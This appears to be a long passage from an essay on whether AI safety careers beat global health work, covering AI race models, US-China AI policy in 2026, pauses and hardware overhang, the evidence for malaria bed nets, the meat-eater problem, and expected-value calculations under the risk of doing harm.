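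President Trump now talks about AI much as people who fear it do, but he opposes controls on it. He calls it "superintelligence", or SI. Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that on 19 November he called it the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, was proud that the United States led the world in it, and opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI".

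The speech is weak evidence that warnings cause races. AI companies also tell governments how powerful their products will be, and rivalry with China gave the United States a reason to race even without warnings. Trump also said that the technology's "bad elements" need careful management. In September he and six technology companies had signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. But the accord is voluntary, so signing it is little evidence of what the companies will do.

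### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

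Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

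Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader takes every precaution, the second team can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. It prefers a nearly 70% chance of success to an enemy's victory. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3. The second team could then win only by dropping all precautions and causing a certain disaster, so it stops trying. The race now has a 70% chance of ending in disaster.

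If teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take the most risks. The table gives the overall chance of disaster in a few cases.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
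| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

*Chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

Ignorance is safest in every row. More knowledge makes things worse in every row except the last, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more than skill. In that case, it is safer for teams to know everything than to know only their own skill.

If real races work like this, an analyst who shows that China has almost caught up with the United States could make both countries less careful. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a deal to slow down might be easier to reach if the United States had a big lead than if the two were about even. This fits the model, in which the leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger.

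But the teams in the model already know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, so they can't learn anything from a warning. Real leaders may underestimate the danger, and evidence of it could make them more careful. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can undermine the trust rivals need to reach an agreement. They recommend reducing enmity, for example through joint projects. Karnofsky has wondered whether countries could agree to aim for a transition to advanced AI without big changes in the balance of power. That might reduce enmity too, since neither side would have to fear total defeat.

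The United States and China have taken small steps towards cooperation while continuing to compete. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel to alert each other to serious incidents. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to share methods of testing models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Six days later Washington announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries (HeadTopics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Bessent said that on 19 November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

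None of these agreements limits how powerful a model either country may build. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that for the incident channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Still, the talks are some evidence that alarm about AI can lead rivals to cooperate as well as to race. The alarm may have come less from campaigners than from events such as the attack on Hugging Face.

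### Concentrating or dispersing power

AI policy has to deal with two dangers that call for opposite measures. If the main danger is that criminals misuse AI or that it escapes human control, the world is safer with a few closely watched projects. If the main danger is that a dictator or a company uses AI to seize power, it is safer with AI in many hands. Requiring a licence for the largest training runs, for example, makes AI projects easier to inspect but gives more power to officials and to the companies that get licences. Publishing models for anyone to run spreads power but also lets criminals run them.

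Karnofsky concludes that most things that "touch policy at all" have a chance "approaching 50%" of doing harm, because they make power either more or less centralised. He thinks the same is true of most other AI work. Even alignment research affects policy, he says, because politicians will respond to how solvable the problem looks.

This conclusion follows only if the shift in power matters more than everything else a measure does. A large, unpredictable shift can outweigh a small but certain benefit, just as long-run effects can outweigh short-run ones. Licensing may well cause such a shift. But many measures shift power much less, and if any harm from the shift would be smaller than the certain benefit, the measure does more good than harm whichever way power shifts.

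Wiblin suggested preparing policies in both directions, so that a government could later choose whichever fitted the greater threat. Karnofsky replied that giving a government an option is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power or what they will want. Suppose a law lets the government take over a company's models in an emergency. There is a 60% chance that a careful government will be in office and use the law to cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a 40% chance that a reckless one will be in office and use it to raise the risk by two. On average, the law raises the risk by 0.2 points. If requiring a court's approval halved the damage a reckless government could do, the law would lower the risk by 0.2 points on average.

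Karnofsky is right that options can do harm, but withholding them can too. A government without emergency powers may seize them in a crisis, with fewer safeguards than a legislature would have written in advance.

### Incident reports and security standards

Some measures look good whichever danger is greater. A rule that companies must report serious incidents helps officials notice both when an AI system escapes control and when a company uses one illegally. It gives the government information without giving it much new power. A report might show rivals how capable a system is, which may be dangerous, judging by the race model, but it would also show them how badly the system can go wrong. Such a rule therefore seems well below 50% likely to do net harm.

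The effect of security standards is harder to judge. Protecting the most powerful models against theft keeps them in a few hands, which concentrates power. Protection against sabotage is better in this respect, because it guards against hidden loyalties, which are dangerous whether people or AI systems plant them. But Wiblin mentioned a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, suggesting that the United States and China might avoid a military AI race if each feared that the other had sabotaged its systems. Better protection would remove that fear.

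Karnofsky also thought it very possible that countries would go ahead with AI they suspected had been sabotaged, because they would expect their rivals to take the same risk. He still thought that making systems less vulnerable could be good. The fact that almost any measure could conceivably backfire doesn't make harm as likely as benefit. The claim that sabotage keeps the peace relies on the strong assumption that leaders will be frightened enough to stop but not so frightened that they rush ahead.

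### Campaigns and party politics

A public campaign can turn AI safety into one party's cause. The other party then has a reason to oppose whatever the campaigners propose, and may repeal their laws when it next wins power.

In the US elections of November 2026, Public First, a group funded partly by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter AI rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its rival, Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million on candidates who favour lighter ones. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These results are a poor measure of which group persuaded more voters, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

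The issue shows signs of becoming partisan. Public First supported candidates from both parties but did better with Democrats, and several of its Republicans lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats ran against the AI industry and won control of Congress. Some now see their victory as a mandate to take on technology companies. But a federal bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so one that only Democrats support will have trouble becoming law.

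Voters are less divided than the parties. In an NBC exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Even if Democrats made up 55% of the voters and all agreed, about a quarter of everyone else would have had to agree too. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) also describes the backlash against AI as bipartisan.

Much of this anger is about data centres and hacking, so AI would probably have become a political issue without any safety campaign. If safety campaigners had stayed out, they would have left the argument to other people. But joining in is also risky, because a movement against data centres may win cheaper electricity for people who live near them and do nothing about catastrophic risks.

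The effects of state AI laws are hard to judge this early. The politicians mainly responsible for writing AI laws in California, Colorado and New York all ran for the House of Representatives. The first two won, but New York's Alex Bores lost his primary even though Public First spent $15 million to support him. A politician can write such a law and still win, but three races are too few to show whether the laws helped the candidates. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so nobody knows yet how well it will work.

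The two groups also disagree about whether Congress should replace state laws with a single national system. Karnofsky's worry about options applies here, because someone who spends years helping to write a strong federal bill may see Congress weaken it but keep the clause that overrides state laws.

### Pauses and the hardware overhang

Supporters of a pause in AI development want to give safety research time to catch up. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Belrose expected chips to keep improving during a pause, because consumer electronics and science need them too. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, the extra computing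 power, known as a hardware overhang, would leave researchers little time to find the faults in one generation of models before the next arrived.

There are few clear precedents for an overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that they are uncommon. In the comments, one reader proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited warships while aircraft kept improving. By his count, the American carrier fleet then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Another reader answered that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. Both points are reasonable, but the treaties ended so close to the war that the example can't show which of the two caused the growth.

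A sudden jump also requires developers to get the better chips quickly. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* treats a recent shortage of hardware as strong evidence against such a jump. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger training projects take longer to plan and build. These objections are strongest if a pause also reduces demand for chips. If a pause covered only training new models, companies would keep buying chips to run existing ones, and could switch those chips to training as soon as the pause ended.

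AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for AI progress after a pause. Progress might resume at its old rate, delaying everything by the length of the pause, or it might catch up with where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects something in between. A pause can therefore delay powerful AI and still leave researchers less time with models that are nearly dangerous.

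Suppose a pause gives researchers five extra years now but shortens that last stage from three years to one. If a year in the last stage is worth two years now, the pause gains five years' worth of research and loses four. If it is worth four, the pause loses eight. Belrose thinks research without capable models is worth very little, and she points to how little progress alignment researchers made before GPT-3. But she was arguing against a pause that would have left researchers with GPT-4. In a pause today, they would have far better models to study, so they would lose less.

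Belrose also thought a worldwide pause very unlikely. If only some countries paused, she argued, the least careful researchers would move to countries that hadn't, or work for them remotely. Trump's speech in November supports her forecast, though a later president may think differently. One reader defended a national pause as a stopgap on the way to international rules, but Belrose replied that advocates can't assume the rules would follow.

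Belrose opposed even a worldwide pause because she thought the global government needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. One objection is that countries already control nuclear material without a world government. But computing power gets cheaper every year, while nuclear material doesn't get easier to make. By her figures, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 6,000 in ten years, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. A short pause largely avoids both this problem and the overhang, since chips would improve by only about a third in one year.

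## How reliably global health work does good

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. The mosquitoes that spread it bite mainly at night, so a net over the bed keeps them off, and insecticide on the net repels or kills them. Premise 2 of the objection, that causes such as global health reliably do good, is strongest for these nets, because researchers tested them in large trials and have kept studying them since.

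### The evidence for bed nets

In a randomised trial of nets, researchers decide by lot who gets them, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. Cochrane's *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a 2018 review, combined five such trials with about 200,000 participants. Child deaths were 17% lower with treated nets than with no nets. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, ran from 11% to 23%, so even its lower end is a clear benefit. These figures include deaths from every cause, so the trials would have found a smaller benefit if the insecticide had poisoned children, or if children saved from malaria had soon died of something else.

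The trials took place between 1987 and 2001. Many mosquitoes can now survive the insecticide. Cochrane found it unclear how much this matters, but did not find it enough to overturn the earlier results. Children are also less likely to die now than during the trials. In the trials, nets saved 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected, which implies that about 33 in 1,000 were dying each year without them. In the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), 8.4% of children now die before they turn five, or about 17 in 1,000 each year, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026). The same 17% fall in deaths there would save about three lives a year for every 1,000 children.

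GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys nets, at $5,500 for 2022–2024. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant, $276 million for the foundation's work in the DRC. It expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. Coefficient Giving (2026), formerly Open Philanthropy, is paying $212 million of the grant.

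The grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only 46 million because it tries to count only the nets that would not have been provided otherwise. Without the grant, the Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets in the DRC. It will now spend that money mostly on delivering nets that the grant has paid for.

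These estimates are easy to dispute, and GiveWell itself calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough". *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading* recalculated an older GiveWell figure of 2.72 deaths prevented per 1,000 years of protection and got 0.98. The critic assumed a lower death rate among children without nets, and rejected GiveWell's adjustment for its view that malaria caused a larger share of deaths than in the trials. An error of that size would raise the cost of saving a life from $5,500 to about $15,000.

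But this doubt is about how much good the nets do, not whether they do any. At $15,000 per life, they would be a worse buy but would still save lives. GiveWell's best guess is that the DRC grant does 16 times as much good as its benchmark, which is giving cash to poor people and counting only what they can buy with it. Its 25th and 75th percentile estimates are 5.4 and 20.8 times the benchmark. An AI project with 51/49 odds is uncertain in a very different way, because it has an almost 50% chance of doing harm.

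### Finding and correcting mistakes

People who work on bed nets can often discover that they were wrong. In survey data from the DRC, more than 80% of children under one slept under a net just after a distribution, about 50% did two years later, and only about 20% did after three years. The nets were wearing out before new ones arrived. GiveWell is therefore paying for distributions every 24 months, instead of every 30, in up to five provinces, according to its *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*.

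GiveWell also checked whether earlier net distributions in DRC had saved lives. Provinces had received nets at different times, so its researchers could compare children born shortly before a distribution with children born shortly after. In April 2026 GiveWell staff described a 27% fall in the risk of death. In August, GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reported a smaller and less certain result from a different method. Among children born in the year after a distribution, mortality was 1.3 percentage points (16%) lower, with an interval from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher.

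That interval includes no effect, so the August figure alone wouldn't convince a sceptic. The evidence was stronger when GiveWell tested all the groups born after a distribution together. The April figure looks too high, because GiveWell's model implied that nets would cut deaths from all causes by at most about 14% in the first year. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. *Net Benefits* (Lim, Fullman and colleagues, 2011) had earlier found that child mortality fell in a range of countries as more households got nets, though such comparisons can't rule out other causes. The case for nets still rests mainly on the trials, and the later evidence broadly agrees with them.

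GiveWell has corrected other estimates both up and down. Trials of vitamin A supplements found 19% fewer deaths among young children, but GiveWell now expects deaths to fall by only 1% to 11% in the places it has studied. It raised its estimate for one programme of cash grants to three or four times the earlier value.

Some programmes turn out not to work. No Lean Season paid the travel costs of poor farm workers in Bangladesh so that they could find jobs elsewhere during the hungry months. In early trials, families who received the money ate better and earned more, and GiveWell made the programme one of its top charities. But a trial of the full-scale programme in 2017 found that the money neither led more people to migrate nor raised incomes. Karen Levy of Evidence Action, which ran the programme, told the radio station WJCT (2019) that if a programme has no impact, "then we'll shut it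 down." Evidence Action stopped raising funds for No Lean Season in November 2018, and GiveWell took it off the list.

After the failed trial, Evidence Action blamed the way it had run No Lean Season that year, changed the design and started another trial. It closed the programme in 2019, before that trial had finished, because it had broken with its local partner over allegations of bribery. Investigators couldn't confirm the allegations, but Evidence Action estimated in *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* that finding a new partner and rebuilding might take one or two years.

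The programme may also have led to deaths. In January 2019 a truck fell onto a shelter where migrant workers were sleeping and killed 13 of them. Five came from families in No Lean Season, and four of those five were boys aged 15 to 17. Evidence Action found no sign in its trials that the programme had led more children to migrate. But if any of the five would have stayed at home without the money, the programme's help led to his death.

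Evidence Action paid for a full-scale trial of its programme and learned from it that the programme was failing. Most charities never pay for such a trial, so Premise 2 is well supported for a few heavily tested programmes but much less so for global health and development as a whole.

### From a good charity to a good career

The trials compared children who had nets with children who didn't. Nobody has run a trial comparing what a charity achieves when it hires a particular applicant with what it achieves when it hires the runner-up. 80,000 Hours relies on figures for what money achieves when it likens a year at the Malaria Consortium to 300 years in rich-country healthcare, and an employee's work may add much less.

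Suppose a charity spends $100 million a year on nets and saves a life for every $5,500, or about 18,000 lives a year. If its logistics manager makes it 0.1% more effective than the runner-up would have, it saves 18 more lives a year. If the manager makes it 0.1% less effective, it saves 18 fewer. An applicant who is 60% sure of being the better of the two has the same odds Wiblin gave for AI work that makes a difference. On average, hiring that applicant saves 3.6 more lives a year than hiring the runner-up. That is an excellent result for one job, but it is far from certain.

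Staff can also do harm through a project that looks promising. GiveWell worries that such a large grant might lead other funders to give less for malaria in DRC. The extra distributions could overload the national malaria programme and make its other work worse. The Against Malaria Foundation will also run some distributions itself, though it has little experience of doing so.

Health work still has an advantage over AI work. The manager knows that having more children sleep under nets is better than having fewer, and surveys can reveal a botched distribution within a year or two. An AI researcher can be the best candidate for the job and do it well, but still find that the project was a mistake.

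The evidence on global health applies most directly to donations. Someone who gives the Against Malaria Foundation $11,000 a year for 40 years would save about 80 lives at $5,500 each, without needing to be better than the other applicants for a job. Other funders may still change what they give in response, and the job that earns the money may do some harm. The objection is about careers, but the safest way to do good through global health may be to work an ordinary job and donate a large amount.

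### The meat-eater problem

A child saved from malaria will eat meat, and some of it may come from animals that suffered on factory farms. Effective altruists call this the *meat-eater problem*. The harm would begin within a few years, so an objector can't avoid the problem by ignoring the distant future.

The size of the problem depends on how many animals farmers raise for each person and how long the animals live. A factory-farmed chicken lives for about six weeks, so someone who eats three a year accounts for 18 weeks of chicken life each year. Saving that person then does more harm than good only if a year of a chicken's life is more than about three times as bad as a year of the person's life is good.

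| Animals raised for one person each year | Animal life for each year of human life | How bad a year of animal life must be to cancel a good human year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 chickens | 0.35 years | 2.9 times as bad as the human year is good |
| 9 chickens, about the world average | 1 year | Equally bad |
| 120 animals, mostly fish and other water animals | 60 years | One-sixtieth as bad |

*Rough illustration, assuming that the 120 animals live for six months on average.*

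The last row comes from dividing 80,000 Hours' figure of a trillion factory-farmed animals a year by the world's population. The first row is closer to life in the DRC today, where people eat very little meat, much of it from small farms or the wild. But a child born there now could live into the 2080s and become much richer, and may eat thousands of farmed fish and shrimp, or may eat lab-grown meat.

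On these numbers, chickens alone are unlikely to make saving a life harmful. If the person saved eats nine chickens a year, someone who thinks a year of a chicken's life is a third as bad as a year of human life is good would still favour the nets. Including fish and shrimp changes the result because there are so many of them. To conclude that the nets do more harm than good, a person has to believe that these animals can suffer, that their lives are worse than no life at all, and that their suffering counts for at least a small fraction of a human's. Many thoughtful people hold all three beliefs, and many others reject at least one.

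Critics also object to weighing a child's life against the meat the child would later eat. By the same reasoning, a lifeguard should let a swimmer drown, especially in a rich country, where people eat far more meat. Someone who accepts the calculation can reply that an unwelcome conclusion isn't necessarily false. But most people hold that eating meat is the eater's responsibility, and that a rescuer shouldn't let someone die to prevent it.

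Donors who do feel responsible can try to compensate. The cage-free egg campaigns cost about 8.5 cents for each hen they kept out of a cage. Someone who eats nine chickens a year for 60 years eats 540, so helping as many hens would cost about $46. A hen outside a cage may still have a bad life, and future campaigns may be more expensive, but even ten times this amount would be under a tenth of the cost of saving a life. However, if animals count for this much, the $5,500 spent on saving a life would probably also do more good if spent on them.

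The meat-eater problem isn't a reason to choose AI work over health work. If AI safety researchers prevent a catastrophe that would have killed everyone, they save billions of meat-eaters. A person who rejects bed nets for this reason should worry at least as much about saving humanity, and should consider a career in animal welfare.

### Population, growth and wild animals

Parents who lose fewer children often choose to have fewer. If two saved lives lead to one fewer birth, the population grows by one person instead of two, and the extra demand for meat is half as large. If the child who is never conceived loses nothing, the nets do as much good as before with half the harm to animals, but if a missed happy life counts as a loss, the benefit shrinks too.

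A larger population could also leave less land and schooling for everyone else. But saving a child would do net harm only if other people's losses added up to more than the value of a whole life, which is hard to believe. A few moral views more easily imply that saving a child is harmful. If only the average wellbeing of the people alive at any moment mattered, saving anyone worse off than average would make the world worse. Hardly anyone accepts that view, because it also implies that the world improves whenever an unusually unhappy person dies.

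GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) says that preventing malaria probably raises people's incomes later in life. Higher incomes benefit these people and their neighbours, but can do net harm if they lead people to buy more meat, on the same assumptions about animals as before, or if economic growth brings dangerous technologies sooner. Children in one of the world's poorest countries will have little influence on when those technologies arrive.

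The effect on wild animals is the hardest to judge. More people usually means more farmland and less forest, and so fewer wild animals, including insects. Most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully. Having fewer of them is an extra benefit of saving people if their lives are mostly bad, and a harm if they are mostly good. Insects are so numerous that either effect could outweigh everything else for someone who gives them even a little moral weight. That person has no good estimate of whether bed nets help or harm overall, while someone who counts only people can set this question aside.

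### Judging nets by every future generation

A child saved by a bed net may have descendants for thousands of years, and nobody can predict what they will do. For this reason, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the odds of bed nets doing good overall are "very close to 50/50".

The objector can reply that she claims only that when people in certain villages get nets, fewer of their children die. She never claimed to know what will happen to distant generations. She can't name the children who would have died, but she can say where they live, and surveyors can go there and count the deaths. The trials support her claim very well, and Karnofsky's remark doesn't contradict it.

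She still needs a reason to set the later effects aside, such as cluelessness (see "Choosing when no probability can be given"). She also has to judge AI work by its effects on people living now. Even then, she is right that the benefits of health work are more reliable, because they have been tested in trials, while the case for AI work rests on arguments and informed guesses.

### Farm animal welfare

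Karnofsky's other example of a robustly good cause is farm animal welfare. It largely avoids the meat-eater problem because it aims to help the animals themselves. But 80,000 Hours reports that the number of vegetarians and vegans has hardly changed after 20 years of advocacy, so a career spent persuading people to give up meat might have made no difference.

Animal welfare campaigning can also backfire. If a campaign makes beef more expensive and people eat chicken instead, more animals suffer, because it takes more than a hundred chickens to replace the meat from one cow. A campaigner can foresee this mistake and avoid it by working on chickens first. Unlike saving children, working on animal welfare also depends on the moral assumption that animals' suffering matters enough to spend a career on.

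### When GiveWell's success helped AI safety

Work in global health can also help AI safety. Karnofsky recalls that when he was co-founding GiveWell, people said it would be "completely nuts" to work there if you understood what was coming with AI. He thinks they were wrong, because GiveWell's success brought a lot of benefits for AI safety. He went on to run Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of the field. He concludes more generally that doing anything well puts people in a good position to do other things well.

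He is judging his own career, and nobody knows what he would have achieved if he had started with AI. His example also makes global health look less predictable. The success that led to grants for AI safety also led to the $30 million grant to OpenAI, which may have sped up AI. If work on AI risk is about as likely to do harm as good, so is the part of GiveWell's influence that came through that work. A typical employee of a malaria charity is unlikely to have that kind of influence.

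Coefficient Giving plans to give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving supports AMF with significant gift*. If those companies prosper, the foundation will be able to buy more nets.

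## How much sign risk lowers expected value

A chance of doing harm lowers a project's expected value, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a project has a probability *p* of doing good worth *b*, and otherwise does harm worth *h*. Its expected value is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*

which is positive when *p* is greater than *h*/(*b* + *h*). A project that could do as much harm as good needs better than even odds. If the harm would be twice as large as the benefit, the odds have to be better than two in three. If it would be half as large, anything above one in three is enough.

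When the harm and the benefit are the same size, the expected value is (2*p* − 1)*b*. Someone who ignored the harm and assumed success would value the project at *b*. Allowing for the harm reduces that estimate to 20% of *b* at odds of 60/40 and to 2% at 51/49. The expected value therefore differs tenfold between Wiblin's and Karnofsky's odds, even though the odds seem close.

Suppose the AI work, if it succeeded, would be *M* times as valuable as an alternative that is sure to do good, such as a donation for bed nets. If the possible harm and benefit of the AI work are equal in size, it has the higher expected value when *M*(2*p* − 1) is more than 1, which means that *p* must be more than 0.5 + 1/(2*M*).

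| Value of AI work if it succeeds (*M*) | Harm half as large as the benefit | Harm as large as the benefit | Harm twice as large as the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the sure alternative | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| 100 times | 34% | 50.5% | 67% |
| 1,000 times | 33.4% | 50.05% | 66.7% |

*Chance of helping above which AI work has the higher expected value.*

Raising the stakes from 100 to 1,000 times the alternative lowers the threshold by less than one percentage point, while doubling the possible harm raises it by at least 15 points. So at least when the odds are close to even, the size of the possible harm matters more than whether AI work is 100 or 1,000 times as important as health work.

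A job in global health also carries sign risk. The charity's logistics manager in the last section had 60/40 odds of being better than the runner-up, so the same formula cuts the value of that job to 20%. If an AI job also has 60/40 odds, the two discounts cancel out. The objection is strongest when the AI job has worse odds than the health job, or when the real alternative is a donation.

### When most work changes nothing

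Wiblin thinks nearly all AI safety work makes no difference in the end. A 90% chance of changing nothing cuts a project's expected value to a tenth. A 60/40 project is then worth 2% of a success, the same as a 51/49 project that always has an effect. For the 60/40 project to beat the sure alternative, a success would have to be worth more than 50 times as much as that alternative, instead of more than five times.

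A large chance of no effect can't turn a good bet into a bad one, because it shrinks the expected benefit and the expected harm in the same proportion. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by the research group Rethink Priorities, gives an example with two options. The first saves ten people with 99% certainty. The second has an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths, and otherwise does nothing. The first saves 9.9 people on average and the second saves a net 18, even though the second usually fails and its worst result is larger than its best. But if the chance of causing the deaths were 2%, the second option's average would be zero, so an error of one percentage point in that estimate would be enough to make the second option worse than the first.

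An estimate that a researcher lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a million is usually an average that already includes the cases in which she achieves nothing. Multiplying it by a 10% chance that she has any effect would count those cases twice.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that work on AI that is "just nonsense" does harm because it distracts people. Small harms of this kind matter when a project's odds are poor. In the 60/40 project with a 90% chance of no effect, the expected benefit is 2% of the benefit of a success. If each outcome counted as having no effect actually did 2.3% as much harm as a success does good, the project would do net harm on average.

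### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a model that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users give a range for each uncertain input, such as how much a project costs or how long humanity will last. The software then runs 150,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs and calculates what the project achieves in each. Whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires is also random, so in some simulations it causes extinction.

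By default, Rethink Priorities gives AI projects a "nontrivial chance" of raising the risk. According to a forum user who copied out the settings, a small AI safety project has a 96.4% chance of no effect. If it has an effect, that effect has a 70% chance of being good. A project that backfires raises the risk by 30% as much as a success would lower it.

Out of 1,000 such projects, about 964 change nothing, 25 help and 11 backfire. The 11 failures cancel out the benefit of about three successes, so the chance of backfiring lowers the expected value by only 13%. This figure is low mainly because it assumes that harm is much smaller than benefit. If a failure did as much harm as a success does good, the loss would be 43%, and if it did a little more than twice as much, the expected value would fall to zero. RLHF and the founding of OpenAI are not evidence that failures are always small.

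Another user reported the model's results for a very large AI safety project, costing $8–28 billion. Its estimated benefit was equivalent to 154 years of healthy life per $1,000. That was about seven times the 21 years for a health programme that just met GiveWell's standard, but only about a fifth of the 719 years for campaigns to help chickens. These results count only the next thousand years, and Rethink's staff asked users not to put much weight on any of the default settings.

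The AI result is also unstable. More than 99.6% of the simulations showed no effect, so the average depends on a handful of extreme cases. When Rethink Priorities allowed for a longer future, the expected value of existential risk projects was positive in some sets of 150,000 simulations and negative in others. It stabilized only after billions of simulations.

Suppose a project prevents extinction in one simulation in a million and causes it in one in two million. It is clearly a good bet, because it prevents extinction twice as often as it causes it. But a set of 150,000 simulations will contain neither outcome 80% of the time, and only disasters about 6% of the time. The real world happens only once, so nobody could learn this project's sign by watching the result.

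Rethink Priorities has since built another model for a fund that divides donations among causes, but the older one is still useful for seeing how the assumption about backfiring affects the result.

### A student's estimate, with harm added

In April 2026 a first-year university student published an estimate of how much good a career in AI safety would do. He was deciding between safety research and starting a company and donating the profits. He assumed a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, and guessed that each doubling of all the safety research ever done would cut that risk by 5%. He expected to have less than four years to work before AI could do the job, and gave himself a 30% chance of adding something that another recruit wouldn't have. He counted about 90 billion people at stake, most of them not yet born. On these assumptions, his research would do as much good as donating $5.1 million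 a year to GiveWell's charities.

The following month he added a correction. He had attributed the 0.75% to a well-known group of forecasters whose 2022 estimate was actually 25%, and had cited a January 2026 forecast that didn't exist. He warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and said he could endorse the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions about AI imply. With a 25% risk and everything else unchanged, the result would be about 33 times higher.

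The student counted a donation as worth only 74% of its face value, mainly because AI might end poverty within a few years and save the same children anyway. This discount is one of the smaller inputs, but it makes AI work look better than it should. As Wiblin pointed out in his interview with Karnofsky, a better malaria treatment in the 2030s can't bring back children who die now. Without the discount, the research is worth about $3.8 million a year in donations.

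A commenter thought the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm. The student suggested adding a 10% chance that the research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. The table applies this and other odds to his original $5.1 million, again assuming that the harm would equal the benefit. The last column counts only the 8 billion people alive today.

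| Chance of helping / harming | Counting future people | Counting only people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to help | $5,100,000 | $450,000 |
| 90/10 | $4,100,000 | $360,000 |
| 60/40 | $1,000,000 | $91,000 |
| 51/49 | $100,000 | $9,000 |
| 49/51 | −$100,000 | −$9,000 |

*Yearly donation to GiveWell's charities that would do as much good as the research.*

Wiblin gave 60/40 odds for the next few decades and 51/49 for the very long run. The fairest comparisons therefore apply 60/40 to people alive today, which gives $91,000, and 51/49 to future people, which gives $100,000. The figures are close by coincidence, but they show that a longer view doesn't have to make AI work look better. Here the longer view raises the stakes about elevenfold, and the worse odds offset nearly all of that increase.

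Either figure is about eight or nine times the $11,000 a year that the donor in the last section gave. Someone who would otherwise donate that much does more expected good through AI research, but a successful founder or banker who would donate $200,000 does more by donating. The long-run figure also depends heavily on the size of the harm: at 51/49, if the harm would be 5% larger than the benefit, the research would do as much expected damage as taking $23,000 a year away from GiveWell's charities.

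### Whether large stakes make up for poor odds

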